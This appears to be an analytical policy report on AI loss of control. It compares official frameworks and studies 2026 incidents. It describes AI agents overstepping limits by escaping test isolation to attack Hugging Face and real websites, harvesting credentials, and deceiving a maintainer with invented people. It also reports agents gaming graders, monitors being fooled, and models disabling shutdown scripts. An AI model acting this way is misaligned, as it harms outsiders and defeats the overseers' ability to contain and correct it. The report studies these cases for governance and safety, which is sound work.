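Measurement problems also kept disempowerment out of the main attempt to classify loss of control. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, but they plotted only the 12 with outcomes concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. This filter was reasonable for ranking blackouts and pandemics, but economic cost might be a misleading measure of slow loss, because an economy that replaced people with cheaper and better AI would probably grow even as people lost control.

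### Would any remedy detect the whole process?

The official texts describe four main kinds of countermeasure to these risks. For jobs, the 2026 Report discusses pacing the introduction of AI, favouring AI that creates new work for people, and tracking adoption and wages. For autonomy, it discusses AI literacy (teaching people to use AI well) and "reliance drills", in which an employer tests whether staff depend too much on AI. TC260 limits delegation by demanding that humans keep the final decision. The table applies each countermeasure to the benefits agency.

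| Countermeasure | What it would reveal or achieve | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking jobs and wages | The fall from 1,000 caseworkers to 20 | Whether the 20 can still overrule the system |
| AI literacy | Caseworkers who know that the system can be wrong | The pressure on them to sign anyway |
| A human final decision | A named person behind every refusal | That the person signs nearly everything |
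| Reliance drills | Caseworkers who overlook planted errors | A harsh new policy that the system applies without error |

None of these would detect the whole process, because each observes only one workplace or one kind of harm. Labour policy comes closest to monitoring the whole economy, and some researchers rely on it heavily. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces gradual loss of control from widespread AI use through lost jobs to people who cannot afford to live. It places much of the risk management "downstream", in managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. Income support would break that chain, but it would not help people who had enough to live on and no longer had any say in decisions.

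Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, for instance by tracking AI's share of economic activity and of company and government decisions. These figures would be more informative together. If AI made 90% of an agency's decisions but people still reversed a fair number of them after public complaints, people would have more influence over that agency than over one where AI made half the decisions and nobody reversed any. There is also no accepted way yet to determine how low human influence can fall before it becomes impossible to restore.

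Governments that measure gradual disempowerment would still have to decide how to respond. They could slow it with rules that reserve certain decisions for people, or by taxing AI to pay for human participation. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence as stopgaps, because the competitive pressure against them grows as AI improves. For example, a country that keeps 1,000 caseworkers has to pay them every year, while a neighbour that uses AI instead does not.

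## What tests and incidents show about the causes

Slow loss of influence is hard to observe, but several sudden failures in the summer of 2026 left detailed records. In each, AI agents did things to outsiders that nobody had asked them to do. There are five possible explanations: a badly specified task, a learned tendency to finish the task by any means, power-seeking, human mistakes in containing the agents, and self-awareness. The records fit some of these much better than others, though they rarely support only one.

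### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the agents were its own.

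The attack on Hugging Face began with impossible tasks. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on the benchmark and inferred that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. Their search for information about this grader led to the attack. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

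METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They used AI to classify the written reasoning of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as seeking to help other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

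A badly specified task explains part of this, since the impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for another route. It does not explain why they took a route they understood was not permitted. OpenAI's instructions made the permitted route clear, and the agents often acknowledged that they were leaving it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

A learned tendency to finish a task by any means is a plausible cause. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one model, which OpenAI called "highly-persistent". The agents were trying to get a score but were mistaken about how to get it, and they presumably learned to pursue scores in training. METR could not confirm this because the agreed scope of its investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI had cut off access to the model, even for its own researchers.

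Power-seeking also fits what happened, if the term includes seeking access as a means to something else. The agents collected credentials and, by 13 July, had administrator rights over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Most of the reasons they gave concerned the grader. Their broader interest in credentials is harder to interpret, because it is consistent with seeking power either as a means or for its own sake.

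The agents gave themselves names, recognised other agents with the same task, and reasoned about what would happen after their own runs ended. They therefore had something like a self-model, but it did not consistently lead them to protect themselves. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the others, and one agent received a request to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they may have had little to lose. Still, their behaviour does not support the idea that a system with a sense of itself will fight to survive.

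OpenAI's containment was clearly faulty. Agents had gained administrator access to the same infrastructure on 26 June. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with the flaw and installed a fresh copy of the software. A day after it restarted the tests, agents were using the new copy to send messages. The faulty containment explains how the agents could work together, but not why they chose to attack. Of 533 agents active on the message board when the attack grew, more than 90% soon joined in. At least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, although it had the same opportunity to join.

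### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a simulated hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm.

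The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, to see what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had judged this acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Containment failed because of these choices, without any agent breaking out of its test environment. At OpenAI, by contrast, the agents found a gap that the company had not intended to leave.

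The task's setup was also partly the cause. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without exceeding the task's scope. But agents misbehaved in some runs even with the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists this omission among five possible factors from the institute's technical report. An explicit ban might have helped, but the attack on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt it would have been enough.

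Comparing the models gives some evidence about learned tendencies. Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 combined. All seven could reach the internet, so access alone cannot explain the difference. Mythos 5 may have had a stronger tendency to finish by any means, or it may have been capable enough to get further.

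There are two other reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. And 44 runs are too few to rule out misconduct by the other models. If each run had a 5% chance of misconduct, there would still be about a 10% chance of seeing none in 44 runs (0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.10).

The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). In stories, a genie grants a wish in a way the person would never have chosen, so the comparison implies that careless instructions are largely to blame. But a human contractor hired for a hacking exercise would know, without being told, not to deceive strangers. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would not need that instruction either. This suggests that the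 training had failed to teach the models limits that people usually leave unstated.

### Anthropic's October report

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further episodes in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by federal, state and local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes models that exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed restrictions on certain public data. Anthropic considered these episodes less severe than earlier ones, but they are still important because some arose during the company's internal use of Claude and not only in tests, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

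Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the form's name and contact fields blank. Power-seeking is a poor explanation, since an anonymous tip brings the sender no money, access or influence. The model may have learned to complete any form it came across, or it may have been given an unclear task and not known the form was real. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need to see the model's instructions and test whether it does the same thing when told that the police will read the form.

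Word choice can also suggest a cause. Anthropic called the actions "unintended", while the headline of Moon (2026) is *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an AI agent can try to do something that the company did not intend.

### Why the same conduct fits several causes

In most of these cases, several things had to go wrong together. In an invented example, agents attack outsiders in 40 of 100 runs when their task is impossible and the network is open. Closing the network alone reduces that to zero, making the task solvable alone reduces it to two, and retraining the model alone reduces it to five. A network engineer, a test designer and a training researcher could each claim to have found the cause, because fixing their own part prevented most or all of the attacks.

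A model's written reasoning doesn't settle what caused an incident either. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four earlier incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. In July, it had described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

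A better method is to repeat a run and change one thing at a time. The table lists changes that could help distinguish between the five explanations.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly specified task | Make the task solvable and state its limits | Misconduct almost disappears |
| Tendency to finish at any cost | Keep the limits clear but the task impossible, then give full marks for reporting that it is impossible | Misconduct persists at first, then falls |
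| Power-seeking for its own sake | Offer extra access that cannot help with the task | The agent takes it anyway |
| Faulty containment | Close the route to the outside | Harm stops, even if attempts continue |
| Self-awareness | Vary what the agent knows about itself and its future | None agreed, because official texts do not define the term |

Anthropic restarted the recorded incidents at chosen points and edited the evidence the model saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its conduct therefore depended heavily on a mistaken belief that it had permission, which clearer instructions could correct.

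Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. When researchers made it clearer that these systems were real, Mythos 5 responded differently from the other model. It acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. This looks more like a tendency to finish the task regardless of harm. Both models had attacked real systems during a hacking exercise, and researchers could tell the causes apart only when they reran the incidents.

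Rerunning an episode also guards against reading too much into a single good outcome. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When researchers reran the episode, the model continued on most of the other attempts.

Finding out where a tendency comes from is harder. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The bias appeared in training runs but did not grow during them, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding it. More alignment training reduced the bias, which is useful for choosing a remedy but does not prove that a lack of such training caused it.

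According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents and, for the most serious, to examine what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. METR would prefer independent researchers to do this work. Limited access constrained METR's own investigation, because it could read what OpenAI's main model had written but could not run the model again under different conditions.

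### Slow loss and future systems

Experiments like these are poorly suited to studying gradual disempowerment, because each run lasted hours or days and involved only one task. A model could pass every test in the table and still be used by a benefits agency whose staff no longer know how to overrule it.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack did, however, produce a small example of reliance on AI. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. METR admitted that it had to defer to the model "to a substantial extent in practice". This shows how people can come to depend on AI when there is more evidence than they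 can read, although three researchers deferring to a model for a few days is not gradual disempowerment.

The tests are also a weak guide to future models. Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that misconduct this severe was possible, so they were unreliable even for the models it already had. In Anthropic's replica of one type of hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, so misconduct does not necessarily increase with every new model. But in related replicas of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful in the real world, or they might readily mistake it for a simulation.

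### How officials used the cases

Officials drew different lessons from these incidents. The UN panel worried most about goals that models acquire in training. In China, TC260 described models that break rules to finish a task, and Hu Naying of CAICT argued that the incidents do not prove consciousness. According to IANS, the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems after Anthropic's October disclosures.

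On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta called the company a "public nuisance" and asked a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from them. Bonta described the models as systems that ignore instructions, cheat on tasks and conceal their misbehaviour. He therefore pointed to the models' learned tendencies as well as poor safeguards, but held the company responsible for both.

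*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. To show this, Bonta has to prove only that OpenAI should have expected an attack of this kind, not why the agents attacked. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that OpenAI allegedly told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. "Loss of control" must mean something much milder here than in the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

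OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point about fairness, since the British tests and Anthropic's disclosures involved other developers' models. But his reply may not help OpenAI on the question of whether it could have foreseen the problem. If the labs had identified it before July, the company had reason to prepare for it.

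### Did the companies' testing arrangements fail?

Some observers mainly blame how the companies ran their tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes Anthropic's incidents to a model acting on a false statement about its environment, not to "a model deciding to break out". The critics of the UN panel similarly blamed corporate oversight for the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

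Network isolation, like TC260's circuit breakers, works whatever the cause of the misconduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent internal tests that used the company's isolation software found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources it was not supposed to reach. The review found other misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a breach of outside systems. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding real-time monitoring.

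This view is incomplete, though, because it understates the models' own role. Mythos 5 kept attacking as evidence grew that it was not in a simulation, so what Anthropic had told it does not fully explain its behavior. Different models also behaved very differently in the same test environments. A model's training affects how often it attempts misconduct, and containment largely determines whether that misconduct reaches outsiders.

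A model's faults can also weaken its containment. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the company's incidents. The monitors would have missed the attack by Mythos 5, because its repeated claim to be in a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

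## Whether the stated cause shapes the countermeasures

After the attacks of 2026, one government might regulate how companies train their models while another might regulate how they isolate their tests, and both could cite the same records. Each might be acting on its own view of the cause. Or officials might pick measures their agencies already have the power and staff to carry out, and explain the choice afterwards. Three comparative studies help to distinguish these possibilities, although none was designed to do so.

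### What the comparative studies examined

Stix and colleagues, who divided loss of control into deviation, bounded and strict, came closest to studying causes. They counted a passage as a scenario only if it described the events leading to the outcome or argued in detail how an AI system could bring it about. They then took the 12 scenarios whose harm they could estimate and sorted them by outcome. Four ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in failures of critical infrastructure, and one each in war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and human manipulation. They did not sort by mechanism because most scenarios had several, often one setting off the next, and they found these largely impossible to separate consistently. If even detailed scenarios are this hard to sort by mechanism, it is unlikely that a single cause can be identified from half a sentence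 in a declaration.

The three degrees therefore measure the size of a disaster. A deviation becomes a bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from an American threshold for national-level events. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so a permanent loss of control that does little financial damage, such as a spam-sending model that nobody can delete, does not fit properly on their chart.

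In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground between the two countries. They extracted 430 passages from 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, which they read in the original languages, and coded each passage by the risks and governance approaches it mentioned. Then they graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak. The two countries apparently agree more on the risks than on how to govern them. Overlap was weak for only one of eight kinds of risk (privacy), but for five of twelve governance approaches, including liability and risk assessments.

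The study did not code the stated causes of loss of control. It included loss of control only in a category of "dangerous capabilities", alongside weapons and persuasion. In that category, Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about self-replication and evasion of human oversight, but far more American discussion of both.

They collected the documents in April 2024, before China's first framework came out on 9 September, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). They also left out state laws, including California's. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the federal executive branch, many of them from the Biden order that President Trump later revoked. Two authors graded each overlap independently and discussed their disagreements, but the team did not formally measure how consistently its members coded the passages.

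Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, studied how the United States, the EU and China describe the problem their rules on algorithms are meant to solve. They used the political theorist Carol Bacchi's method of working backwards from a policy to the problem it assumes. On their reading, American policy assumes an "innovation gap", European policy a "trust deficit" and Chinese policy a "stability risk", and these framings produced different kinds of regulation.

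Mark and Morison's method makes it hard to test whether the way a government frames a problem shapes its remedy, though their work appears to support that idea directly. A researcher who infers the problem from the policy will naturally find that the two match. Mark and Morison also chose their documents, from 2020 to early 2025, for their prominence, and studied public-sector decisions, such as welfare and court rulings, not loss of control. Their most useful finding here counts against the idea. After 2024, all three governments began to favour innovation over precaution, although their descriptions of the problem still differed.

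### The main texts compared

The table covers the official texts with the most material on loss of control. Where a measure has no named responsible party, the last column gives the most likely one.

| Text | Stated cause | Where the measures apply | Main countermeasures | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 International AI Safety Report | Capability, harmful propensity and opportunity together | Training, oversight and deployment | None recommended; surveys research and limits on access | Policymakers and developers |
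| Bletchley Declaration | Misalignment and poor understanding of models | Research and testing | Evaluations, transparency, shared science | Developers and governments |
| TC260's framework 1.0 | Fast progress, with self-awareness among the possible results | AI in key sectors | Emergency controls | Probably operators |
| TC260's framework 2.0 | A sudden leap in capability | Critical stages of a system's operation | Human final decision, circuit breakers, one-click control | Probably operators |
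| TC260's framework 3.0 | Models that break rules to finish tasks, with insufficient alignment listed separately | Agents in use | Monitoring, warnings, emergency response, agent risk management | Mainly companies |
| EU code of practice | Misalignment, listed with capabilities and behaviours | Development, release and use | Tests, risk tiers, safeguards, incident reports | Companies that sign |
| California's SB 53 | Powerful capabilities and careless developers, in the findings only | Company procedures | Published framework, incident reports | Large developers |
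| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A divergent goal, as one of seven alternatives | Before release | Federal testing | Department of Energy and developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Not stated | Internal use and release | Independent verification, emergency orders | Developers, verifiers and the Commerce Secretary |
| Manchester Compact | AI that improves itself | International principles | Openness, outside checks, ability to step in | G20 governments and developers |

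If the stated cause determined the countermeasures, an author who changed the explanation would also change the countermeasures. Two texts would propose similar countermeasures when, and only when, they stated similar causes.

### One committee, three explanations

The Chinese standards committee TC260 gave three explanations for loss of control in two years, and it added measures each time the explanation changed: circuit breakers in 2025 and risk management for agents in 2026. Cause and measure are even more closely linked for some other risks in the series. Sheehan and Singer point out that version 2.0 pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures. It traces one danger to models' knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the matching measure is to keep sensitive data on those subjects out of training. Engineers can find and delete such data, which they can't do with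 a cause like "a leap in intelligence".

A concrete cause does not guarantee a useful countermeasure, though. Version 2.0 also warns that flaws in an open model can spread to every product built on it, but it proposes only stronger assessment of such flaws, a response that Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

The bigger difficulty is that the technology changed at the same time as the framework. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that version 3.0 pays more attention to agents because, since late 2025, AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, with effects that can reach the physical world. The spread of agents could have changed both the stated cause and the countermeasures without either influencing the other. China's record is consistent with the claim that the stated cause shapes the countermeasures, but three versions by one committee are weak evidence for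 it.

### Similar causes in Brussels and Washington

The EU's code of practice and the American Hawley–Blumenthal bill both name misalignment as a cause, and both rely on testing, which is a sensible way to check whether a model has the wrong goal. Otherwise, their approaches differ greatly. Under the EU code, a company does much of the testing itself, brings in outside evaluators and sets its own risk tiers. Under the American bill, the Department of Energy would run the tests, and a developer that released a model without taking part would face a heavy fine.

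The shared cause may explain why both texts call for tests, but not who runs them or what happens to a company that refuses. The comparison is a little unfair, because the code had to attract voluntary signatures, while the two senators faced few limits on what they could put in a bill that has not left committee.

California's law has no misalignment clause and hardly any theory of why a model would escape. It still requires large developers to set capability thresholds, describe their safeguards and report certain incidents, much as signatories do in Europe.

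### The same switch for different causes

Some form of human override appears in texts that explain loss of control very differently. TC260 recommended one-click control to guard against a sudden leap in AI. Andy Burnham, who worries about AI that improves itself, wants people to be able to step in when it goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act gives no cause, but it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model.

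Officials can agree on an override because it doesn't commit them to a theory of why control would be lost. The term "loss of control" probably helps too, since a minister who warns of it will want to promise a way to keep control.

These overrides work differently. A circuit breaker can stop one system in a fraction of a second without human approval, while an order from the Commerce Secretary goes to a company and relies on its staff to obey. The cause of the loss of control also affects how well each would work. In version 3.0, TC260 warns that models which disable shutdown scripts raise new problems for "interruptibility" (可中断性). An engineer who took that warning seriously would still install a switch but would put it where the model could not reach it, so the cause here affects the design of the remedy more than the choice of remedy.

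### Powers, habits, incidents and industry

Several institutions responded to the July attack on Hugging Face, so their responses can be compared. A member of Congress sought containment language for a bill, the EU's AI Office requested information, and California's attorney general went to court. In China, TC260's framework included a passage on models that break out of isolation to improve their test scores and then intrude into real outside systems. The passage cites industry reports and names no company, but its description fits the attack, which became public two months before the framework appeared.

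Incidents affect what officials write about and when, but they explain much less about the countermeasures officials choose, because each institution used the measures it already had. Existing legal powers are therefore the strongest alternative to the stated cause as an explanation for these choices. Mark and Morison note that the EU's AI Act extends the approach of product-safety law to algorithms. A drafter following that approach will ask for assessments and documentation whether the danger is a misaligned goal or faulty wiring.

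A drafting body's habits can also shape the countermeasures. Siddiqui and colleagues found that CAICT, the Chinese state-affiliated institute, tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same group as gambling and pornography. Such a test checks whether a model produces forbidden text, but not how much easier the model makes it to build a weapon, which was the concern in the American documents. TC260 is a cybersecurity committee and, as expected, its advice on agents covers stolen credentials and excessive permissions. Institutional interest may matter too. Geopolitechs argues that China's internet regulator maintains its influence through the annual updates, which gives it a reason to publish something new each September.

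Industry pressure seems to affect how strict the rules are more than what kind of rules they are. Mark and Morison describe how California's governor vetoed a tougher AI safety bill in 2024 after opponents said it would harm competitiveness, and how China's final 2023 rules on generative AI were less strict than the draft after companies objected. The EU withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in February 2025, days after announcing a €200 billion investment plan. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Mark and Morison's evidence ends before the incidents of 2026, and the EU's recent demands on OpenAI and Anthropic do not look like a move toward weaker rules.

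A government's general attitude to AI probably also shapes its countermeasures. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Policymakers with that view will tend to seek better management of AI rather than a halt to its development, whatever cause the latest framework gives for loss of control.

Of these explanations, legal powers best account for who has to act and what happens if they don't. The stated cause influences technical details more, mainly when it involves something an engineer can inspect, such as training data or an agent's permissions.

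### When the assumed cause is wrong

Even if officials choose a remedy for reasons other than the stated cause, it has to work against whatever actually goes wrong. A stop button is a poor defence against slow dependence, since a benefits agency that relies on AI to make payments wouldn't press a button that also stopped them. Better alignment training does nothing about a thief who has stolen an agent's credentials. Network isolation can keep a model away from outsiders, but it won't help if the model designs a flawed successor that employees then release.

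Misjudging how often each cause occurs matters much more for some remedies than for others. Suppose a regulator can adopt only one measure. Retraining would prevent 90% of the incidents that start with a bad objective but only 10% of those that start with a badly isolated test. Isolation would prevent 65% of both kinds. If 70% of incidents start with a bad objective, retraining prevents 66% of all incidents (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) and isolation prevents 65%. If the true share is 50%, retraining prevents only 50% of all incidents, while isolation still prevents 65%.

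The numbers are invented, and a real regulator would want both measures. But the example shows why a remedy that works moderately well against several causes can be the better choice when nobody is sure which cause is responsible.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

Stix and colleagues propose a set of remedies of this kind. They argue that researchers have not agreed on which capabilities and propensities could lead to a loss of control, what smaller skills make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. Policymakers should therefore also work on three things outside the model, which they can change now:

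- **Deployment context** is the combination of a task and the place where the system does it. Software that transcribes old military records poses less danger than software that helps to select targets, though both work for the army. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself among the high-stakes settings, and they would refuse some uses outright, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.
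- **Affordances** are roughly what the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls access, such as an internet connection or an email account. The developer or deployer should ask whether the task really needs each one.
- **Permissions** narrow what a system may do with its affordances. An agent might be able to open a social media site and read posts but have no authority to publish any.

A hospital could give its purchasing agent access only to approved suppliers and let it place orders only up to a fixed sum. These limits would contain the damage from either a bad objective or a software bug. They have to be technical barriers, because instructions alone may not stop an agent. OpenAI's agents often acknowledged that they had no authority to attack Hugging Face, but attacked it anyway.

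Barring an agent from opening accounts or running code makes it safer partly by making it less useful, which is the main drawback. Stix and colleagues expect economic and military competition to push organisations to give agents wider access. They also expect that more advanced systems may persuade people to grant them extra permissions or find ways around the limits. They present the approach as a complement to work on capabilities and doubt that it will be enough in the long run. By then, they argue, society will also need emergency plans, close monitoring and rigorous testing.

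The proposal also depends partly on assumptions about causes. Stix and colleagues want people to consider every action that an affordance could enable. An internet connection enables too many actions to consider them all, so an engineer must decide which dangers to take seriously, and that requires some idea of how things go wrong. The approach also does little about slow dependence on AI. A benefits agency could ask at each stage whether its system needed one more permission for its task and honestly answer yes, because the task kept growing.

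Another option is to watch for warning signs. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to detect threats. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that only looked right in training, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Its scale runs from level 0, with no indicators, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. An observer can check for most of these indicators without knowing why a model misbehaves.

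### An agent that exceeds its authority in a test

Suppose a large AI developer is testing an unreleased model on a programming task. The model finds a password in a log file, uses it to gain administrator rights on the company's computers, gives itself more processing time, and finishes the task. Nobody is hurt, nothing leaves the company's network, and an engineer cancels the password that afternoon.

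China's TC260 describes this behaviour closely, as a model taking system permissions without authorisation to complete a task. According to CCTV News, companies should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal and be able to detect, locate and deal with problems. Industry bodies could also share incident notices so that others can learn from them. But the framework is guidance, so it does not oblige companies to report incidents.

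Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model in internal testing. If it does, the company must assess and mitigate the risk under Article 55. A company that follows the EU's code of practice would probably treat the episode as a near miss and revise its risk assessment, including its account of how control might fail. It would face a reporting deadline, of five days, only if the episode counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office might count an agent's use of a password without permission as such a breach, but the company could reply that it had lost nothing.

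In California, the company does not have to report a loss of control, because nobody died or was injured. It must still follow its published framework, which has to cover models that circumvent oversight during internal use. It must also include its assessments of such risks in its regular summary to the state. If the agent had also edited the log to hide what it did, that might count as a deceptive technique against the developer. The exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception would not apply, because this programming test was not designed for that purpose. The company would then have to report within 15 days, but only if the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

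Why the agent acted makes little difference to any of these duties. It may have acted only to finish its task, or because of a more general tendency to collect access. In the EU, the company would need to find out which to revise its assessment properly, but in California it could satisfy the reporting rules without knowing. On the scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose, the episode by itself would be level 1, an indicator seen only in a controlled test.

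### An agency that can no longer decide without AI

In the benefits agency described earlier, 20 caseworkers sign nearly every decision that an AI system drafts. Suppose the agency has since scrapped its old procedures and nobody on the staff could decide a difficult claim without the system. The system makes few mistakes, and its underlying model has always followed instructions.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation's limits on automated decisions would apply, as would the AI Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems once they take effect, but neither law treats the case as loss of control. The AI Act would also give a claimant the right to a meaningful explanation of the part AI played in the decision. The agency could meet many of these requirements with attentive caseworkers and well-written explanations. Mark and Morison observe that a right to an explanation often leaves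 the underlying imbalance of power in place. The model's developer would have little to add, because the EU's code lists only sources of risk within the model.

In China, the Personal Information Protection Law requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and it lets people ask for an explanation and refuse some of these decisions. But Mark and Morison point out that the law has broad exemptions for state agencies, and that Chinese policy mostly treats private platforms as the source of the problem. TC260's advice that humans should keep the final decision fits the case better, but it is not binding, and the agency could say it already complies because a person signs every decision.

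California's frontier AI law regulates developers, so it would not apply to the agency. The developer would have nothing to report either, because no model has evaded control and there has been no incident. A claimant who suspected discrimination could rely on older protections, such as civil rights law, but those cover unfair treatment of individuals, not an agency's ability to work without its software.

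Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. Yet all seven of their indicators describe something wrong with a model, so this agency would remain at level 0 as long as its software worked properly.
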